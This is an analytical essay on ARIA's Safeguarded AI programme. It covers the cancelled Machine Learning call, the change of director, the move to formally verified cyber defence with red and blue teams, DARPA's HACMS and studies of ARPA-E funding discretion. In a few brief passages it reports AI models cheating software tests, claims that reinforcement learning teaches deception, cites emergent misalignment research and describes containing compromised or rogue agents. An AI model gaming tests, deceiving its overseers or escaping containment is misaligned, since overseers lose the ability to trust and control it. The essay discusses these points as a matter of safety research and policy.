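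The second reason undermines the original purpose of the Applications area. ARIA says on its programme page that it had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way of supplying AI to customers than a general-purpose chat service. This protects the public only if people with harmful plans cannot get equally capable AI elsewhere. ARIA says that progress at the frontier falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available" (dual-use means usable for both helpful and harmful purposes). It names no model, dangerous capability or incident, which makes the claim hard to check. In July 2026 Dalrymple still thought that the US and China could agree to reserve the most capable models for vetted organisations. The two positions are compatible if models good enough for serious cyberattacks are already public and more dangerous ones are not.

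Ammann wrote in the second thesis only that international consensus had become less likely. Dalrymple went further when he spoke to The Cognitive Revolution in July 2026. He cited a Reuters report from the end of 2025 about a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. He argued that a joint slowdown was no longer viable once China's leaders had good reason to believe the project would work. The report almost certainly came too late to have influenced the cancellation.

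He also argued that racing had become more attractive because governments and companies now see less danger in AI. The game in the first thesis bears this out. Dalrymple had assumed a 50% chance of an accident under mainstream AI development. If that figure is 5%, close to his own later estimate of the risk of human extinction, and the other assumptions stay the same, the payoffs become:

| Payoff to a player who chooses | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
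|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Mainstream | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Mainstream development is now the better choice whatever the rival does. Both players would still prefer joint restraint (0.66 each) to a race (0.52 each), but neither has a reason to hold back. Under these numbers, complete technical success would not have produced the agreement the programme was aiming for.

ARIA never tested the fourth assumption, that the UK could host a strong enough Machine Learning team. Dalrymple expected to choose none of the teams, but he said this was because the work had lost value, and he did not criticise them.

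### Where the money and the work went

ARIA moved the £18m to the Tooling area. The calls for that area had totalled about £24m, or 41% of the programme's budget, and the extra money would raise its share to about £42m, or 71%. By May 2026 Ammann had reported that Tooling was fully funded. ARIA lists no new Tooling call after the cancellation, so it seems to have committed the money without another open competition, perhaps by extending the work of teams it already funded.

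Tooling teams had been building for systems that control physical equipment, such as power grids. Dalrymple now wanted their tools to also cover software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge.

In the Applications area, ARIA dropped the planned second phase, worth just over £8m, in which two to four teams would have built products for physical systems. Teams from the first phase kept their funding until their scheduled end dates, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress.

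The cancellation also left two other jobs without an owner. Under the call's timetable, the Machine Learning organisation would have approved the requirements for the Tooling software in May 2026 and taken over maintenance of the code in August or September 2027. Dalrymple had planned to give the software to this organisation, which ARIA then decided not to create. In the second thesis, Ammann lists the maintenance and governance of the software after the programme ends as an open question.

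The change also reversed Dalrymple's approach to security. He had wanted a secure non-profit to develop the machine-learning methods because he feared misuse. Now he expected AI companies to develop them, and he wanted to help. In the November interview, he suggested that companies could train their models on problems from the toolkit, such as verifying a firewall. A model can pass software tests by cheating, but fooling a proof checker is much harder because the proof has to cover every case. Dalrymple did not say whether he still worried about misuse. Perhaps he thought companies would build such models anyway, in which case a secure British laboratory could no longer prevent misuse.

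### The cost to applicants

No applicant appears to have published an account of what they lost through the cancellation, and ARIA has not said how many teams were preparing bids. The instructions give some idea of the work involved. ARIA said when it first invited expressions of interest that it would support several groups for about four months while they worked out a proposed organisation's governance, security, economic model, recruitment and fundraising. The final call required applicants to submit 30 to 50 pages.

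Applicants also needed the £3.6m in outside pledges and, ideally, letters from researchers who had agreed to join. Those funders and researchers had committed to an organisation that might have existed by January 2026, and some may have put off other plans.

ARIA's direct loss was probably no more than the £1m first-phase budget, about 6% of the award. Teams without first-phase funding paid for their own work. Cancelling the call just before the deadline would have saved them very little, since they had presumably done most of the writing. Dalrymple had warned applicants that he might fund nobody, but they could reasonably have expected him to read their bids first. Good candidates may hesitate the next time ARIA asks people to design a whole institution before it commits any money.

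### A fast correction or a late one

On a favourable reading of ARIA's interview, a director with real authority noticed that his plan was out of date and corrected it within days. ARIA never signed an £18m contract, and it did not spend the programme's last two years defending a plan that the programme director no longer believed in. Dalrymple also explained his reasoning in public, under his own name, which few funders do when they cancel a call.

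But by his own account, he had not thought of stopping. He expected to run the selection to the end and probably reject everyone. The early stop depended on Rowstron, who had joined ARIA only in June 2025, when the agency was looking for somebody to challenge its programmes more closely. Without him, ARIA would probably have reached the same result by December, so the quick decision saved two or three months and some work for the reviewers. That was a modest but useful gain in a programme due to finish in 2027.

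The less favourable reading is that a foreseeable error had shaped the programme since early 2024. For about 20 months, Dalrymple reserved almost a third of the budget for the Machine Learning area and planned the other areas around it. He could hardly have known the pace of progress when he wrote the first thesis. By the time he opened the Machine Learning calls, however, METR had published its estimate that the time horizon of AI models doubles every seven months. At that rate, the time horizon of ordinary models would grow about 11-fold during the two years of the award, and at the faster rate measured since 2024, about 100-fold. Even at the slower rate, he should have asked what a specialised team could still add by the end of 2027.

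He put the question to the applicants rather than answering it himself. If he had answered it in June 2025, he might never have opened the £18m call. Applicants would then have avoided a summer's work, and Tooling would have had the money several months earlier.

The less favourable reading is more accurate about the forecast. ARIA handled the error well once someone pointed it out, and it lost little money because Dalrymple had left the largest award until last. The delay probably mattered more than the £1m, because it left only about two years to spend £18m on something else.

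### What a committee could have done

A committee running the same call could also have funded nobody. It would normally have waited for the bids, sent them to reviewers and met in November. By then it would have had the applicants' test results, so its decision might have been slower but better informed. Applicants could also have learned what was wrong with their proposals.

The criteria would have made it harder for a committee to refuse a good bid. Dalrymple had promised to judge applicants on their technical ability, their plan for the organisation, their motivation and the benefit to the UK, none of which covers whether the work is still needed. Each committee member could also have assumed that someone else was responsible for asking whether the call still made sense.

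A panel would have found it harder to move the money than to cancel the call. A panel usually controls only the budget of its own call. If it makes no award, the money goes back to whoever set the budget, who then has to approve a new purpose and often a new competition. Dalrymple was responsible for all three areas and needed only Gur's agreement to move £18m from one to another. This freedom was a clearer advantage of the single-director model than the speed of the cancellation. It also meant that nobody outside ARIA compared a larger Tooling area with other uses for the money.

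### Dalrymple's later views

In the November interview, Dalrymple gave "shorter timelines to societal change from AI" as a reason to work on software, where results come sooner than in physical infrastructure. By July 2026 he thought the original plan would be ready too late. In 2022 he had estimated that it would take five to ten years, which many people considered far too optimistic. He now said it would have had to be ready already to keep the world from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence. He estimated that AI capable of catastrophic-scale transformation was at least a year away.

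At the same time, he became much less worried that AI would cause human extinction. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026, while still programme director, he cut his estimate of the probability from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on good values. In July he told The Cognitive Revolution that the figure was below 5%. He still expects some rogue AI systems, but thinks a larger number of well-behaved ones will cooperate to contain them, using formal tools to prove things to each other.

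He gave two kinds of evidence for this optimism. The first is research showing that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can also turn bad in many other ways, including praising Hitler. Dalrymple infers that models have something like a single scale from good to evil, so training in one virtue should improve the rest. The second is his own long conversations with models. He began to find them wise in 2025, starting with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. He admits that he cannot pass this evidence on to anyone else.

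Other researchers are more cautious. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to break down once they are. Dalrymple's lower figure for the chance of extinction is still 5%.

ARIA did not cite this change of view as a reason for cancelling the Machine Learning area. But the first thesis assumed that nobody could trust powerful AI, and its author was coming to trust such AI more in the same months that he lost interest in training specialised models under tight security. Outsiders cannot tell how much one change influenced the other.

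His later views also conflict with part of the new plan. In November 2025 he wanted AI companies to use feedback from proof checkers in training. In July 2026 he advised them to give up reinforcement learning from automatically verified rewards, which includes this kind of training, because he thinks it teaches models to deceive. He would rather have models grade their own work against good values. His objection may apply less strongly to proof checkers, which are harder to cheat than the software tests he mainly had in mind.

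## Handing the programme to a second director

Dalrymple no longer ran Safeguarded AI by the time he gave that advice. Early in 2026 he became its Technical Advisor, and Ammann took over as programme director. ARIA presented the move as his own decision, made after he had launched the programme and laid its technical foundations, and gave no further reason. He had led the programme for almost three years, about the usual length of a director's term.

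Ammann had spent nearly a decade working on the risks of advanced AI. She founded Principles of Intelligence, an organisation that brings together AI researchers, neuroscientists and physicists to study how intelligent behaviour works. She had also worked on hardware guarantees and on ways for parties that distrust each other to check safety claims. According to ARIA, she had helped run Safeguarded AI since before it began. Agustín Martínez Suñé, a researcher in formal verification and machine learning who came from Oxford, now holds her former post as the programme's science and technology lead.

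### How independent is an internal successor?

In April 2026, ARIA used this handover as an example of how its programmes "are designed to outlive their founders". It argued that most organisations would see such a change as something to stabilise because they assume that continuity produces progress, whereas ARIA "assumes something different". Its deputy chief executive, Pippy James, called stasis the agency's enemy. In ARIA's *100 days in* (2026), Fisher likewise praised term limits for bringing in people who see old decisions with fresh eyes.

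ARIA was more reassuring to the funded teams, telling them that Tooling contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same and that Ammann already knew the work and the people. The teams probably wanted to hear this, but it is only an argument for continuity. A programme can outlive its founder because somebody keeps the contracts going, or because somebody new can decide that the founder was wrong. Appointing an insider makes it very likely that the contracts will continue, but less likely that the new director will overrule the founder.

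Ammann was already closely involved with the programme's approach before she became director. She had co-written the position paper on guaranteed safe AI, defended the approach against its critics, and taken part in the conversation that ended the Machine Learning call. The programme had also begun moving into cybersecurity under Dalrymple. In ARIA's interview of November 2025, he proposed a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control, many of which now run over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

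Dalrymple has become fairly confident that models will turn out well, but Ammann treats this as an open question in the second thesis. She wants to keep checking whether alignment methods still work as models become more capable, and whether it is safe to assume that people can steer frontier models through 2030. Her plan depends less on the answer than his later views do, because a proof checker can reject bad work from an untrustworthy model.

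An outsider might have questioned more, but would have had little room to act. The programme had less than two years left, and by May 2026 ARIA had committed all the Tooling money. A new director who rejected the whole approach could have stopped projects, but would have struggled to design, advertise and finish replacements by the end of 2027. An insider was a sensible choice at that stage, but choosing one meant that the handover did not give the programme the independent review it had lacked in 2024.

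### The two theses compared

Ammann published a completely new document in May 2026 instead of revising Dalrymple's.

| | First thesis | Second thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Nobody can guarantee that powerful AI will act safely | AI agents write software faster than anyone can verify it |
| Goal | Show that frontier AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees | Make modelling and verification fast and cheap enough to strengthen the systems society depends on |
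| Theory of change | Demonstrations persuade rival states and companies to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Verified components protect users, other people build on the open tools, and the results change what experts think is achievable |
| Areas | Tooling, Machine Learning, Applications | Tooling, Applications |
| Test of success | Each area refutes a sceptic's claim, with a demonstration in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds | Convincing applications to important systems, and a toolkit that makes them possible |
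| End date | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |

Most of the programme's mathematics stayed the same under Ammann, who still wants one language in which people can combine models from different fields. Ammann compares this to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. A specification can still set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. A small, trusted checker still confirms each certificate, and the tools are still open source. The programme also still includes the backup controller for physical systems, although power grids and factories now come after cybersecurity.

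The second thesis also describes how the toolkit's database should work when most of its users are AI agents. An ordinary database can enforce simple rules, such as refusing a negative number in a column of ages. Ammann wants one that can refuse a change unless it comes with a proof. If a rule requires a controller to keep a grid's frequency within set limits, an agent that rewrites part of the controller would have to attach a proof that the rule still holds, and the database would recheck only what the change affects. Many agents could work on their own copies at once and merge the results later. If two changes clashed, the software would report which requirement they broke, whereas today's tools report only which lines of text differ.

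People still have to approve the specifications, so a separate part of Tooling develops ways to show reviewers the edge cases and hidden assumptions in them.

Ammann dropped the idea that the whole world might agree to require a gatekeeper for powerful AI. She still hopes for a wider effect, which she calls "discursive impact", in which working examples change what safety researchers, engineers and standards bodies believe is possible. But her plan no longer depends on an agreement between rival powers, because if one water company installs a verified component, its customers benefit whatever anyone else does.

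The programme also dropped the dedicated Machine Learning institution and the three claims to refute. Dalrymple had named demonstrations that could visibly fail, whereas Ammann asks for "credible proof points" and gives no figure for how much software the teams should verify or how far the cost of proof should fall. She plans to keep adjusting what counts as ambitious as AI improves. This makes it difficult to show that the programme has missed its target, although a fixed target might well have become trivial within a year.

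By August 2026 ARIA had also moved Safeguarded AI out of Mathematics for Safe AI, the opportunity space that Dalrymple had defined. It now belongs to the Trust Everything, Everywhere opportunity space, alongside the Scaling Trust programme.

### The case for verified cyber defence

ARIA opened a £20m call for cybersecurity projects on 20 May 2026. AI models had begun to find serious flaws in well-guarded software, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The threat has grown since then. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help.

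Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Ammann argued for going further in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. She said that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders must also install each repair, which is slow in a system that cannot easily be shut down. Each repair also fixes only one flaw.

A proof could rule out whole classes of flaws at once. Let B be everything a program can do, whatever input it receives, and S everything its specification allows:

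1. B is contained in S, so no input can make the program do anything else.
2. Nothing in S is useful to an attacker.

If both are true, an attacker who can only send data to the program has nothing to exploit. The argument has the same form as Ammann's earlier defence of world models, but its first step is better supported, because a program is itself a mathematical object, while nobody can prove that a model of the weather leaves nothing out. The chip that runs the program is still a source of uncertainty, since its makers may have described its behaviour only in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose.

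The second step depends on people choosing the right specification. Ammann's letter mentions a project in which a general-purpose AI model rewrote zlib, a very widely used compression library, in the language of the proof assistant Lean. It then proved that

decompress(compress(x)) = x for every file x.

This is an impressive result, but the equation alone would also be true of a program that never compressed anything. It also covers only files that the compressor produced, and an attacker would send other files. A security team would need further theorems about damaged and malicious files. Ammann accepts that getting specifications right for real systems, at scale, "remains genuinely hard".

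Proof also does not cover attacks that do not exploit faulty code, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. ARIA estimates that the attacks it hopes to prevent account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cybercrime.

### Sprints, blue teams and a red team

ARIA calls the teams that build verified components "blue teams". It planned to fund three to six of them, at roughly £2.5m to £3.5m each, and one red team, at £2m to £3m, to attack those components. No organisation may do both jobs. Blue-team applicants wrote at most five pages, which was much less work than bidding for the Machine Learning award had been.

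Work runs in eight-week sprints. A blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a stated specification. The red team watches with full access, then spends a week trying to break the result and reports every attempt. In the last week the blue team studies the report and agrees its next target with ARIA. The period from the planned start on 1 September 2026 to the finish at the end of November 2027 allows seven or eight sprints. A team that started on schedule would have had its first red-team report in October.

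The programme director now has more continuous control than Dalrymple designed for himself. Dalrymple reviewed the Platform teams after 12 months, whereas Ammann's team must approve every blue team's target every eight weeks. This makes it easier to change direction, which should reduce the chance of another plan lasting 20 months after its assumptions have weakened. Each team also depends more on the director's judgement about targets.

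A blue team will typically have two to four people and may spend an average of £200,000 per sprint on computing. Over seven sprints that comes to £1.4m, around half of a typical award. Teams keep ownership of their software but must publish all specifications and proofs. If they take no steps towards using or selling a component within a year of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require them to release it openly. These terms are stricter than usual for ARIA because a verified component only protects people if it is installed.

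One of the example targets in the call returns to the programme's original concern with untrustworthy AI. It is a runtime, the software environment in which an AI agent operates, that gives the agent unforgeable tokens for the files, tools and network connections it may use and blocks access to anything else. The designers assume that an attacker may have taken over the agent, and they prove only that it cannot exceed the access it already holds. They can prove this without a model of the outside world, but the guarantee is much weaker than the one Dalrymple's gatekeeper would have given. For example, an agent with permission to send email could still send a harmful one.

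### Awards since July 2026

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. Eight awards would use up about £20m even at the bottom of the planned ranges, so some are probably smaller or the budget has grown. The red team may also have more to do than ARIA expected, since ARIA asked it in the call to handle three to five blue teams at a time.

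It is unclear where all the money for the £20m call comes from. If the whole £18m from Machine Learning went to Tooling, the Tooling calls total about £42m. The first phases of Applications and Machine Learning had combined budgets of another £6.4m, which leaves less than £11m of the programme's £59m. ARIA may have spent less than planned on earlier work, moved less to Tooling or added new money, but the programme page still gives the total as £59m.

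The call remains open to blue teams. ARIA first planned to consider late applications about once a month but now considers them in quarterly batches. ARIA expects to make only a small number of awards this way and may make none in a given round.

### The HACMS precedent

Dalrymple and Ammann both cite High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017, as evidence that verified software can keep out skilled attackers. The fullest account, *The HACMS program* (2017), is by insiders. Fisher started the programme, and her co-authors, Launchbury and Richards, worked at DARPA.

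HACMS covered quadcopters, helicopters and cars. Researchers developed their methods on open vehicles that everyone could study, and specialists then applied those methods to restricted ones. For aircraft, the open vehicle was a commercial quadcopter and the restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. DARPA assumed that attackers knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but had no physical access to it.

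The programme began by giving a red team of professional hackers six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles. The team found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator's commands, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

In the first of three 18-month phases, researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a new language that prevents common memory errors, and added an operating system built to high standards of assurance. They proved three properties:

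- the software is free of the memory errors that many attacks exploit;
- the quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or lacks proper authentication;
- every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually reaches its motor controller.

The third property does not cover jamming, which can stop a message from arriving. The new version had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and kept almost all of the original functions, but only about 80% of the GPS navigation. The red team again had six weeks with the source code and could not break in.

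Few organisations can replace all their software, so in the second phase the researchers tested a more realistic setup. They ran an unverified camera program on Linux, on the same computer as the critical code, and used the formally verified seL4 kernel to keep the two apart. The red team received full administrator rights over the Linux side, but in six weeks they could not break out of it or disturb the flight. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was in the air, and destroyed the camera program without affecting anything needed to fly.

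Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. In the final phase, researchers gave both aircraft a verified geofence, which overrides other software to keep them inside a permitted area. The geofence still worked on the helicopter even when a disloyal mechanic or a camera supplier had planted malicious code.

ARIA says in its announcement of Fisher's appointment that hackers tried to seize the helicopter while two test pilots were flying it. Fisher and colleagues report flight tests and security tests of the helicopter, which are a strong result in themselves, but the airborne attack they describe was on the quadcopter.

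### What proof cost

Proofs of full correctness took far more work than the programs themselves. Fisher and colleagues collected figures for several systems.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (operating-system kernel) | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 |
| CertiKOS (runs several operating systems on one machine) | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 |
| RockSalt (isolates code in a web browser) | 100 | 10,000 | Under 2 |
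| CompCert (compiler) | 42,000 with proof | Included | 3 |
| FSCQ (file system) | 24,000 with proof | Included | Under 5 |

The figure for seL4 leaves out nine person-years the team spent improving its tools. ARIA's cybersecurity call gives a higher total of 27 person-years. Even at 13 person-years per 10,000 lines, a full proof for the quadcopter's 80,000 lines would have taken about 104 person-years. The HACMS researchers avoided this by proving simpler properties of most of the code and relying on seL4 to contain the rest. seL4 and CompCert also existed before DARPA decided to fund HACMS. Ammann's teams can use both, but they are also meant to benefit from a toolkit whose mathematics other teams are still working out.

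AI could change these costs greatly. The call cites a test in which ordinary AI models wrote verified programs from specifications for 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. HACMS does not show whether such methods will scale to large systems, because people did its hardest proofs.

The HACMS proofs also concern only software. They show whether a program can ever do a certain thing, whereas Dalrymple's central idea was to bound the probability of harm in an uncertain physical world, which the HACMS teams did not attempt. In moving towards cybersecurity, Safeguarded AI has chosen the part of its agenda with the best evidence behind it and postponed the work on bounding physical harm that made it unusual.

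Fisher and colleagues warned that formal methods "are not a magic wand" and explained how proofs can mislead. When researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs, they found 325 bugs, including a few in CompCert, a compiler with a verified core. Those few were in an unverified part of CompCert and in its model of the hardware. The researchers found no bugs in the verified core after six years of computer time spent testing it.

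ARIA credits HACMS with a blueprint that some of the largest technology companies now use. But Ammann writes in her letter that formal methods remain a specialist's tool and have never become standard in industry.

### When the chief executive shares the director's convictions

According to Hertz Foundation's *Kathleen Fisher*, Fisher was a programme manager at DARPA from 2011 to 2014, so she left about three years before HACMS ended, and someone else ran its last phase. HACMS is therefore better evidence for ARIA's claim about programmes outliving their founders than Safeguarded AI is so far. Fisher returned to DARPA in 2021 and later directed its Information Innovation Office, which had more than 50 programmes and a $500m portfolio. In 2023 DARPA honoured HACMS as its most influential programme of the decade, according to SXSW London's *Kathleen Fisher*.

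ARIA announced Fisher's appointment as chief executive on 19 November 2025. Times Higher Education expected the appointment to raise questions about a shift towards defence research (*Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive*, 2025). Nine days after the announcement, ARIA published the interview in which Dalrymple proposed the verified firewall, cited HACMS and pointed out that Fisher, who had led HACMS, would soon be running ARIA. ARIA then made cybersecurity the focus of Applications and opened the £20m call about three months after Fisher took over.

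Nothing in the public record suggests that Fisher asked for any of this. AI models were becoming dangerously good at hacking, and anyone looking for a proven defence based on formal methods would have come across HACMS. But it must be easier to propose a plan to a chief executive who made her name with a similar one, and Fisher told ARIA that the programme is "really close to my background". Outsiders cannot tell how much her background mattered.

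Fisher's expertise makes some kinds of oversight much stronger. She can tell a meaningful proof from a trivial one, knows which assumptions tend to fail, and has seen what a serious attack involves. For example, she might well ask whether one week is enough for Ammann's red team when the HACMS red team had six. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Ammann's team can prepare during the build and use AI, but few chief executives would think to make it. She also requires every programme director to write a plan for getting results into use, where formal methods have usually stalled.

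The second director is less likely to ask whether the money should go to something other than formal methods. The chief executive approves the director's choice of projects, but the director, her technical adviser and the chief executive had all championed formal verification before taking their present roles. Rowstron, who suggested stopping the Machine Learning call, had moved to another post by the end of March 2026. ARIA's conflict-of-interest rules do not help with this problem, because belief in a method is a qualification for the job.

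The red team is independent of the blue teams, but its task is to test whether a component survives attack, not whether the proof was worth the cost. HACMS did not fully settle that question either, because its researchers introduced a safer programming language and proofs together, and the language alone would have stopped many attacks. ARIA could separate their effects by giving the red team a second version of some components, written in a memory-safe language and repaired with AI bug-finding tools on the same budget, but without security proofs. If the attackers did no better against that version, the case for spending £20m on proof would be much weaker.

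## What other ARPA-style agencies show about one person's discretion

ARIA is too young for anyone to know whether its directors choose well, but the American agencies it copied have a longer record. The best data come from the energy agency ARPA-E, which made its first awards in 2009. Outside experts score the full proposals it receives, but the programme director can ignore the scores, so researchers can compare what the directors funded with what a conventional panel would have funded.

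### How far directors depart from the reviewers

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 full proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015 for programmes with specific technical targets. A typical proposal had three reviewers, who scored it from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, technical merit, team and management plan. ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals. The head of the agency formally chooses, but staff said he or she almost always follows the programme director's recommendation.

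Goldstein and Kearney called a winning proposal "promoted" if choosing the same number of proposals in that programme by score alone would have excluded it. In a programme on batteries for electric vehicles, for example, ARPA-E chose 9 of 74 proposals, so any winner ranked tenth or lower was promoted.

Of the 165 projects completed by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted, compared with about 69% expected if the directors' choices had been unrelated to the scores. By this measure, their choices were closer to a lottery than to the reviewers' ranking. But the scores did matter. Each extra point in a proposal's mean score was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of selection, about two-fifths of the increase expected under a strict ranking.

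ARPA-E's directors also tended to favour proposals that divided the reviewers, which suggests they shared Gur's liking for ideas that split the experts. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that a proposal with scores of 2, 3.5 and 5 was about 14 percentage points more likely to win than one with scores of 3, 3.5 and 4. Both average 3.5, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. This result is no longer statistically significant if proposals with fewer than three reviews are left out. A firmer finding is that one enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal, while one hostile reviewer did it little harm. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" also did better than others with the same mean score.

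Programme directors also had reason to depart from the scores when several proposals shared the same idea. A reviewer sees only a few proposals, while the director sees them all and can avoid funding duplicates. The battery programme included new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. Directors may have promoted some projects because they filled a gap in a programme.

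### How the promoted projects performed

To compare results, Goldstein and Kearney used this model, in slightly simplified notation:

Y = a + b × promoted + c × ln(award) + programme effect + organisation effect + error

Y is 1 if a project produced a given output, such as a patent application, and 0 otherwise. "Promoted" is also 1 or 0, so b is the difference between promoted projects and the rest in the probability of producing that output, after allowing for award size, programme and type of organisation. The table gives b in percentage points, with the line drawn first by mean score and then by lowest score. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

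| Output | Share of all 165 projects | Promoted despite a low mean score | Promoted despite a low minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −6 (−20 to +9) | −2 (−19 to +15) |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 (−20 to +25) | −14 (−27 to −1) |
| Market engagement, such as private investment or a product | 32% | +3 (−14 to +20) | +1 (−14 to +16) |

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that promoted projects did equally well on average. Their data are consistent with this, but are too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction. The worst result is for projects that at least one reviewer had scored badly, which were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. This was one of two differences that stood out among 15 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce.

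More basically, nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have done. Directors may have seen merit that reviewers missed, but promoted projects would also do about as well as the others if neither directors nor reviewers could predict success. In that case, a lottery would have served ARPA-E equally well and cost less to run.

Publications and patents are also only early signs. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) points out that one great success can justify many failures, which makes an agency of this kind very hard to evaluate. If one project in 1,000 transformed an industry, a portfolio of 165 projects would have an 85% chance of containing no such success. If good directors doubled each project's chance, the chance of none would still be 72%. Supporters can therefore always argue that the model needs more time, and they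 may be right.

### Changing and ending projects

A director's discretion continues after the awards. *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), which the US National Academies produced at the request of Congress, reports that directors rate each project green, yellow or red every quarter. A red project has missed important milestones and may not recover. Directors and teams often rewrite the milestones together, making them harder if the work is going well and dropping those that are out of reach. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. The share of projects with changes is probably higher, because the agency's database did not separately record changes within a milestone.

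Directors seldom ended projects early. The assessment reports 25 early terminations among 440 completed projects, but elsewhere puts the number of completed projects at 234, so the rate was between 6% and 11%. On average, projects gained $0.2m in funding and half a year in duration.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) treats these powers as options in the financial sense, meaning rights that the holder need not use. To take an invented example, suppose a £3m project has a one in ten chance of producing a benefit worth £20m. If the funder always pays to the end, it loses £1m on average. If the director can recognise two-thirds of the failures after spending £1m, and never stops a success by mistake, the average cost falls to £1.8m and the project gains £0.2m on average, so a funder who can stop early can take more risk at the start.

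In ARPA-E's records, directors reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good, as they should under this logic. Projects they shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects of similar final size. The directors may have correctly identified weak projects, or the cuts may have caused the poorer results.

The quarterly ratings are also relevant to whether a funder should fix its stopping rules in advance. Projects rated red in one quarter were red again in the next 66% of the time. A rule that closed every project after two red quarters in a row would therefore have ended roughly two-thirds of those that turned red, including some that later recovered. The National Academies preferred to leave room for judgement, since a team might fall behind only because its leader was ill. This is a good reason not to end individual projects automatically. It applies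 less to the Machine Learning call in Safeguarded AI, because the progress of frontier models made that work less valuable however well any one team performed.

Changes of director did no visible harm to projects at ARPA-E. About 70% of projects had at least one change, and they were no more likely than the rest to end early or finish with a red rating. They were more likely to lead to a patent application, perhaps partly because the analysis controlled for a project's planned length rather than its final length. A project that runs over has more time both to change director and to file a patent.

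### Later evaluations of ARPA-E

A second National Academies committee reported in August 2026 that companies with an ARPA-E award went on to gain more patents and follow-on funding than rejected applicants, according to the report's press release, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026). Grist reports that ARPA-E made more than $4bn in awards, which were followed by over $20bn in further funding and over 1,400 patents. The committee also found that, for about 40% of grants, other companies moved into the same technology after an ARPA-E project had shown it was feasible.

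Comparing winners with rejected applicants is much better than making no comparison, but it mixes two effects. Winners may do better because the money and advice helped them, or because the director picked companies that would have done well anyway. Economists often separate these effects by comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off score, who should be nearly alike. ARPA-E has no such cut-off because its directors are free to ignore the scores, which makes the agency's effects harder to measure.

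An earlier study was less favourable on funding. UMass Amherst reports that its researchers compared 25 start-ups funded by ARPA-E with similar companies, including some rejected applicants. The funded companies did well on patents but were no more successful at raising venture capital, surviving, being bought or going public. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the study left out start-ups that grew out of university research, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*. The 2026 committee examined a longer record, so its more positive result on funding probably deserves more weight, though "follow-on funding" may include more than venture capital.

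The committee also noticed that ARPA-E now hires more directors late in their careers and from national laboratories, and fewer who have worked only in industry. A large majority of directors have never worked at a start-up. The committee recommended performance measures that reward risk-taking, which suggests that a fixed term and wide discretion are not enough to make directors take risks.

Most of this evidence comes from people close to ARPA-E. The agency paid for the 2026 evaluation, and the National Academies disclosed conflicts of interest for two committee members. One advises a firm that invests in clean energy companies, some funded by ARPA-E, and the other oversees staff with ARPA-E grants. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the 2017 committee, and Goldstein and Kearney were its consultants. Kearney also invests with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. These ties do not make the numbers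 wrong, and few outsiders could have obtained the data, but independent researchers have repeated very little of the work.

ARIA could produce stronger evidence from its own programmes. *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)* (Buck, 2022) urged new agencies to vary their methods deliberately so that they could later tell what had worked. For example, a director could choose most of the projects in a call and let the reviewers' scores decide the rest. With a few hundred awards across all its programmes, ARIA might then be able to compare the two ways of choosing, which ARPA-E's records do not allow.

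### How DARPA managers build research communities

Most of what is known about DARPA, the original agency, comes from interviews and histories. The famous successes, such as the internet and GPS, appear in the agency's anniversary publications and in almost every argument for copying it. Programmes that led nowhere are less well documented, and DARPA has very rarely let academic researchers into its archives.

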